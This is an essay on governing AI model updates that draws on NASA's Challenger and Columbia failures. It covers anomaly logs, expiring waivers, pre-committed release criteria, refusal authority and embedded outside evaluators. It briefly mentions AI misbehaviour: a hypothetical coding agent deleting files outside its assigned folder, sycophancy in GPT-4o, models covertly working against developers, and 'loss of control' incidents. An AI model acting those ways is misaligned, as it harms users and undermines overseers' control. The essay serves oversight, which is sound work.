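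An AI developer can keep a single anomaly log for all versions of a system, covering test failures, monitoring alarms, user complaints and testers' doubts. Each entry should give the snapshot date, what happened and under what conditions, how many runs under the same conditions were uneventful, the worst plausible outcome and the suspected cause. Staff should group entries by behaviour rather than version, so that a reviewer of version 10 can see that the same problem occurred in versions 3, 6 and 8.

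Before each release, the developer should also write down the result it expects on each important measure, then record the actual result beside it afterwards. NASA had predictions but often failed to act when they were wrong. On the April 1985 flight that led to the launch constraint, the secondary O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.032 inches, eight times the predicted maximum. A senior official at Headquarters was then told that a higher leak-test pressure would reduce the erosion. By then NASA had used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded.

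A useful prediction includes a range that is narrow enough for a result to fall outside it. Feynman noted that some of the data behind Thiokol's erosion formula were twice the predicted value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted should not have been a surprise. Reviewers should also record unexpectedly good results, because a sudden fall in the violation rate may mean that test prompts have leaked or that a new grader is missing violations.

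Staff should close an entry only after they have fixed the cause and checked the fix. Brian Russell of Thiokol described almost exactly this rule to the Commission, although his request to close the O-ring problem gave 17 reasons and no completed fix. Nobody should lower an anomaly's risk class just because several months have passed without harm; that should require new evidence about the cause, such as an experiment in which the behaviour stops when the suspected cause is removed.

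### Waivers that expire

A waiver should name the requirement, the reason for the exception, any extra safeguard, an expiry date and a single owner. When it expires, the requirement should apply again automatically, so that the next release stops unless the owner has solved the problem. If a waiver lasts until someone objects, the developer has in effect changed the requirement.

An expiry date on a waiver is not enough if renewal becomes routine. NASA's booster manager had to waive the O-ring launch constraint separately for each flight, which gave him six chances to reconsider. Russell told the Commission that he had not realized there was a formal constraint, and his colleague Robert Ebeling agreed. A developer could renew a waiver only once, and only with evidence that did not exist when it first granted the waiver. After that, it would have to fix the problem, switch off the affected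 feature or openly propose a new requirement under its re-baselining rules.

A strict limit may block an update that contains an urgent security fix. The developer can often avoid delaying the fix by applying it to the version already in use and holding back the other changes.

Reviewers should consider all open waivers together. One might let an agent act without a person's approval, and another might accept a monitor that misses a tenth of harmful actions. Each waiver could be reasonable if the safeguard relaxed by the other were still fully in place.

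### Deciding before the results arrive

Feynman wrote that when engineers could not keep up with the launch schedule, NASA altered its criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that it could still certify flights in time. A developer can make such changes harder by committing to its release criteria, including the sample size and the rule for repeating a test, before anyone sees the results.

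Repeating a flagged test until it gives a clean result makes a worse version more likely to be released. Suppose a test has an 80 percent chance of flagging a version that has become worse. If reviewers repeat the test after each flag, up to three attempts in total, and release the version after the first clean result, its chance of release rises from 20 to 49 percent. A better rule would allow one repeat on fresh prompts and judge the version on both samples combined.

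The developer can plan its responses to monitoring alarms in the same way. For example, staff might run an old snapshot on the same prompts within one working day, to check whether the test itself is at fault. They might read 100 answers from before and after the change within five days. If the cause is still unknown after ten days, the developer would stop releasing updates until someone finds it. For the most dangerous behaviours, it might restore the last fully reviewed version immediately. Staff should need a waiver to depart from the plan, even when they have a good reason.

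### One anomaly through three releases

Suppose a coding agent must not delete files outside the folder a user assigns it. The developer tests each version on 500 tasks, and three successive versions break this rule in 2, 4 and 9 tasks. The table shows how two teams might record these results.

| Result before release | Handled badly | Handled well |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1: 2 of 500 | Serious. No owner. "Monitor." | Serious. One-release waiver with a named owner; the agent must ask before any deletion outside the folder. Prediction: new instructions will cut the count to 0 or 1. |
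| Release 2: 4 of 500 | Now minor, because no user has complained. "Known issue, similar to last time." | Still serious, since the prediction was wrong. All 4 cases were among the 60 longest tasks. One renewal, with long tasks switched off. Prediction: repeating the user's instructions every hour will stop the deletions. |
| Release 3: 9 of 500 | Closed, because the entry is more than six months old. | No second renewal, so the release waits. With hourly reminders, 0 deletions in 300 new long tasks. Release goes ahead; entry stays open for one more version. |

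The first team never sees an alarming change. The rises from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 9 are not statistically significant, but the rise from 2 to 9 is significant in a test that looks only for worsening. The team also lacks the information it needs to find the cause, because it did not record how long the other 496 tasks took.

The second team recorded the length of every task. If length made no difference, the chance that all four deletions would fall among the 60 longest tasks was only about 1 in 5,000. A pattern found by searching old data can still be misleading, so the team wrote down a prediction and tested it on 300 new long tasks. At the rate in release 2, it would have expected about 20 deletions. It found none, but the rate on long tasks could still be as high as 1 percent, so the team keeps the entry open. This approach requires a delayed release, a disabled feature and 300 extra runs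 of several hours each.

### Too many open anomalies

No developer can investigate everything this thoroughly. If every odd answer gets an entry, reviewers will soon face hundreds of open anomalies and start approving them in bulk. NASA made matters worse when it responded to this kind of burden. It cut safety problems from the reports in 1983, and in December 1985 Marshall asked contractors to close problems because they were old.

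Triage, or deciding which anomalies to investigate first, is a better answer. Suppose a release produces 40 anomalies, two of them important, and the staff have time to investigate ten. If they choose at random, they will find an average of 0.5 important ones. If their ranking gives each important anomaly an 80 percent chance of being in the top ten, they will find an average of 1.6.

After Challenger, NASA drew up a method for ranking the possible failures on its Critical Items List. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit called it a significant step forward but wanted it simpler and clearer. For AI updates, a simple method could rank anomalies by the worst plausible outcome, how well staff understand the cause and whether the behaviour is becoming more common. It should not rank them by the harm seen so far, because that would put most near-misses at the bottom.

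Staff can leave low-ranked anomalies uninvestigated as long as they keep counting them. An entry should move up the list if its count doubles or if it appears in three releases in a row. Staff should also investigate a few randomly chosen low-ranked entries at each review, to learn how often the ranking is wrong. Feynman described temperature sensors on the Shuttle that sometimes failed. NASA was still using them 18 months later, and eventually had to call off a launch because two failed at the same time.

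A developer also needs to adjust the threshold for opening an entry. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* treats a warning threshold as something an organization can optimize. As with the limits on control charts, the developer can set the threshold low for behaviour that could cause severe harm and higher for matters of style.

Even a well-ranked log is useful only if people want to read it. NASA built databases of anomalies after the Challenger accident, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the agency was again not concerned enough about departures from expected performance. A study of anomalies in NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, reported in Design World, found that the agency was more likely to recognize near-misses, instead of counting them as successes, when its leaders emphasized safety.

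## Who can refuse an update, and whether independence has worked

Somebody needs the power to refuse an update, because even a good anomaly log can only record that a problem has appeared in three releases in a row. It cannot block the fourth release. The developer also needs a rule for what happens when the evidence is unclear.

### Who has to prove what

Either the developer must show that an update is safe enough, or an objector must show that it is not. This choice matters mainly when there is little evidence, because whoever has the burden of proof then usually loses.

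NASA's rules required managers to show that a launch was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that schedule pressure had reversed this by 1986, so that engineers who urged caution had to prove the launch unsafe. The same thing happened after foam hit Columbia's wing. Managers asked why engineers needed photographs of the damage, but the engineers could hardly prove that the wing was damaged without the photographs.

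The choice of statistical test also determines who has the burden of proof. The "no detected harm" rule puts it on the objector, and a non-inferiority test puts it on the developer.

The burden of proof placed on an objector can change which updates are released. Suppose delaying an update for two weeks of extra tests would cost the equivalent of $1 million, and releasing a harmful one would cost $50 million. If the tests would settle whether the update is harmful, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 2 percent. But if an objector had to show that harm was more likely than not, every update with a chance of harm between 2 and 50 percent would be released without the tests. The 2 percent threshold rises if the update fixes a dangerous fault in the current version, because waiting then costs more.

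Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a model safe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether an advanced model would work against human control. Requiring the developer to prove safety beyond doubt would prevent every release, but objectors could stop almost none if they had to prove danger.

A more workable rule would require the developer to produce the evidence it had specified in advance, and require an objector only to raise a specific doubt, which the developer would then have to investigate. When OpenAI's testers said that the new GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, they could not have proved that it was sycophantic. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have released the model until it found out what they had noticed.

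### Five ways to make refusal possible

A technical authority is a person or office that owns the technical requirements, decides on every waiver and is not responsible for the schedule. At an AI developer, it would control the limits, the reference versions and the anchor items. Because it has to agree to each exception as it arises, it is more useful than an authority that can only veto an update on release day, when the company may already have announced the product.

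Adding more reviewers is less effective if they all rely on the same information. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60 percent chance of noticing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same summary from the release team, and the summary leaves out the fault, all three will miss it. Extra reviewers can also block good updates. If each of the three independently refuses 10 percent of good updates, and any of them can stop a release, the developer will lose or delay about 27 percent of them.

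A developer can make one reviewer more independent by withholding the earlier approvals until they have recorded a decision. The reviewer would base that decision on the new version, the current limits and the test results, then read the old approvals and waivers and explain any disagreement. The reviewer needs this history to notice whether a fault has recurred.

Some evidence from forensic science suggests that context can sway experts. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues reported an experiment with five fingerprint examiners. Each examiner saw a pair of prints that they had years earlier judged to be a match, but was told that the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their answer. The experiment was tiny and did not involve AI, so it supports trying blinded review but does not show how much it would help. A developer could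 try blinded review on a random fifth of its updates, and mix in the files of previously approved versions to see whether reviewers would still approve them.

Companies also need a procedure for handling dissent. Barkett and colleagues propose that they document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to release. A written answer makes an objection harder to forget, but a manager can still give an inadequate answer and proceed with the release. The objector should therefore be able to take an unsatisfactory answer to someone who can stop the release.

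Barkett and colleagues want AI to have outside evaluators like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The evaluators' funding and access would not depend on the developer. Independence gives the Board credibility without a veto, since it can recommend changes but cannot ground an aircraft.

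They also recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reports, modelled on aviation's reporting system. People are more willing to report a mistake if they will not lose their job over it. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean either more incidents or more trust in the system. The reports are therefore better for finding problems than for measuring how often they occur.

### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

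NASA had already tried to make its safety staff independent after the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, and NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the head of that office did not have direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programs and field centers for money.

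The US General Accounting Office warned in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA did not centralize the funding. In 1999 another review found that the safety organization was not independent enough, and in 2002 a task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. NASA had heard much the same criticism for 16 years, and had grown used to the safety organization's lack of independence as it might to any other recurring anomaly.

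The 2002 task force suggested requiring "three keys" to certify a flight, one each for NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety function. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent function should be able to stop flight preparations or intervene after launch.

NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but they concluded that this did not reflect reality. If an AI company makes a similar claim, a reviewer there should ask when somebody last used this power and what happened to them afterwards.

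### What NASA built, and how it performed

The investigators' main organizational recommendation in 2003 was an independent technical authority. It would control the technical requirements and all waivers to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority and gave named engineers, called warrant holders, responsibility for particular systems. In 2006 Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator since 2005, replaced the warrants with a line of authority that ran through the engineering departments at the field centers and remained separate from the program managers' line.

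The first Shuttle flight after the Columbia accident launched on 26 July 2005. A camera on the External Tank filmed a nearly one-pound piece of foam breaking off a ramp that protected cables and pipes. The piece was about half as heavy as the one that had hit Columbia, and it missed the orbiter. NASA had considered that ramp before the flight and left it in place, partly because it had rarely shed foam.

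The next day, with the crew still in orbit, NASA announced that the Shuttle would not fly again until engineers had dealt with the foam. The next launch came almost a year later, after NASA had removed the ramp. In October 2002, by contrast, managers had responded to a foam strike with an "action" and kept flying. NASA had learned to take foam seriously, but this case was easy to recognize because the piece was large, a camera had filmed it, and the same hazard had killed seven people two years earlier.

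At the review before that next launch, in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because smaller foam ramps on the tank could still shed dangerous pieces. Griffin overruled them, and the flight returned safely. Scolese and O'Connor had recorded their objections but did not press them further, because they thought the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the Shuttle were damaged.

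Their objections reached the person who made the decision, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections in 1986. Griffin also took responsibility openly, and the crew had a possible refuge. But the technical authority could not refuse the launch, because Griffin, as administrator, had the final say. The safe return does not show that he was right. The Shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing another vehicle, and by the formula used for Challenger, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 13 percent per flight.

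The spacewalk of 16 July 2013 exposed a different weakness. More than a liter of water leaked into the helmet of the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano and covered his eyes and nose. He got back inside partly by feel. The water came from the suit's cooling system, where contamination had blocked a part that separates water from air.

Parmitano had also found water in his helmet after a spacewalk a week earlier. The team on the ground blamed his drink bag and did not investigate properly before sending him out again. NASA's investigators found that people had come to see small amounts of water in a helmet as normal and believed that drink bags leaked. Flight controllers were also reluctant to open a formal anomaly report because they thought it took too much work, and the program wanted to use as much of the crew's time as possible for research.

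By 2013 NASA's staff had probably heard more about normalization of deviance than the staff of almost any other organization. Their training does not seem to have helped them recognize it in a new place. They had learned that foam was dangerous, but water in a helmet was a different hazard. NASA did learn about that hazard after it nearly killed an astronaut. When another astronaut found a much smaller amount of water in his helmet in March 2022, the agency suspended routine spacewalks for months.

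A stronger technical authority might not have stopped the 2013 spacewalk either, since nobody had opened an investigation for it to review. The power to refuse is useful only if the person who has it hears about problems. NASA's experience suggests that, besides appointing someone who can refuse an update, an AI developer should make anomalies quick to report and test the suspected cause of each one before closing it. These are only a few cases from one agency, and nobody knows how NASA would have performed after 2003 without its reforms.

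### The embedded evaluators

AI developers began a similar experiment in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company this way are called embedded evaluators.

The case for embedded evaluators resembles the case for reviewing a whole history of updates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by prompting a model.

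Anthropic moved first, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. The table gives the main terms for five of the arrangements.

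| Evaluator | Appointment and payment | Access | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it; METR takes no payment | Similar to internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it and pays it | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, among others |
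| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it and approves its staff; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Released models only, with redactions | OpenAI's alignment evaluations; six weeks |

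These terms let the evaluators report a problem but not block a release. At most, a critical report might persuade the company, its board or the public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access there. Objections can therefore bypass the release team, much as Barkett and colleagues recommend.

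None of the five arrangements includes a review of every update or of the whole series. METR's separate work at OpenAI will begin with a single training run, the company's largest of its kind so far. Evaluators could still use their access to look for drift by asking for the oldest working version, every past limit and the list of waivers. METR is in the best position to do this at Anthropic because it has reviewed a series of the company's risk reports since October 2025. If it asked some of the same questions each time, it could compare the answers across reports.

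### The September pledge and the November terms

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

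Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. It also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

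These limits may discourage the informal conversations through which an outsider would learn about an accepted fault. OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the fired employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

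OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Employees outside the approved list can be added on request. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

The November terms improve on OpenAI's earlier practice but fall short of the September pledge. Anyone judging the next round of access should compare it with the pledge as well as the pilots, or "employee-like" could gradually come to mean whatever the latest agreement allows.

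### The White House accord and state law

Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said its November pilots supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

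The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to force a company to hold back an update. CNBC noted in October that nobody had settled how evaluators should be funded, how much access they should have or who they should report to. Until those questions are settled, a company could satisfy the pledge by choosing a friendly auditor and giving it little to review.

State law could create a duty that a developer cannot simply drop, and the measures to examine here are Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors. A registry can identify who is qualified to audit, but it does not by itself make a developer hire an auditor, give them access to its systems or wait for the result. A legal duty to be audited goes further, but the developer might still choose and pay the auditor, and if audits are yearly, dozens of updates could go out between them. Anyone relying on either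 measure should check whether the auditor has to compare the current system with an earlier fixed version or only confirm that the company followed its latest policy.

States can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may deter other companies, but it comes too late to block the update that prompted it.

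### Objections to outside review

Critics worry most about capture, in which reviewers come to serve the company they review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators examine. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

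METR's record offers some evidence that independent review can work. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey behind the section for its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other faults. In November, METR again disagreed publicly with the company, over whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on Anthropic for access, and a company can decline to invite a critic back. An outside body that appointed evaluators for fixed terms and paid them from a shared fund would remove most of the pressure this puts on them.

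Some capture comes from familiarity rather than money or access. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company may get used to the same anomalies as its staff. Rotating evaluators would help, as would an occasional blinded review by someone new.

Outsiders may also lack the expertise or time to judge. Barkett and colleagues observe that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems mainly by building them. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents that had much worse judgment than human researchers. This is a serious problem for anyone judging whether a model is safe in general, but checking for drift is easier. An outsider does not need to know how to build a model to see that a limit has risen from 3 to 5 percent, that a waiver has expired or that nobody has run the original version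 on the new tests.

Delay is a stronger objection to reviewing every update than to letting someone refuse one. METR's review of the August Risk Report did not appear until November, and no developer could wait that long for each small change. But an embedded evaluator could see results as they arrive and would need to step in only when a trigger for full review applies. Urgent security fixes could go out under a short waiver in the meantime. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided the delay has a fixed limit.

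The companies' main concern is leaks. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster and make the risks worse.

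His argument is plausible for the details of how Anthropic trains its models, but it applies much less to the evidence needed to detect drift. A developer could publish the violation rates of its first and latest versions on the same tests, the current limit and every previous one, and the number of open waivers, without revealing to competitors how it trains its models.
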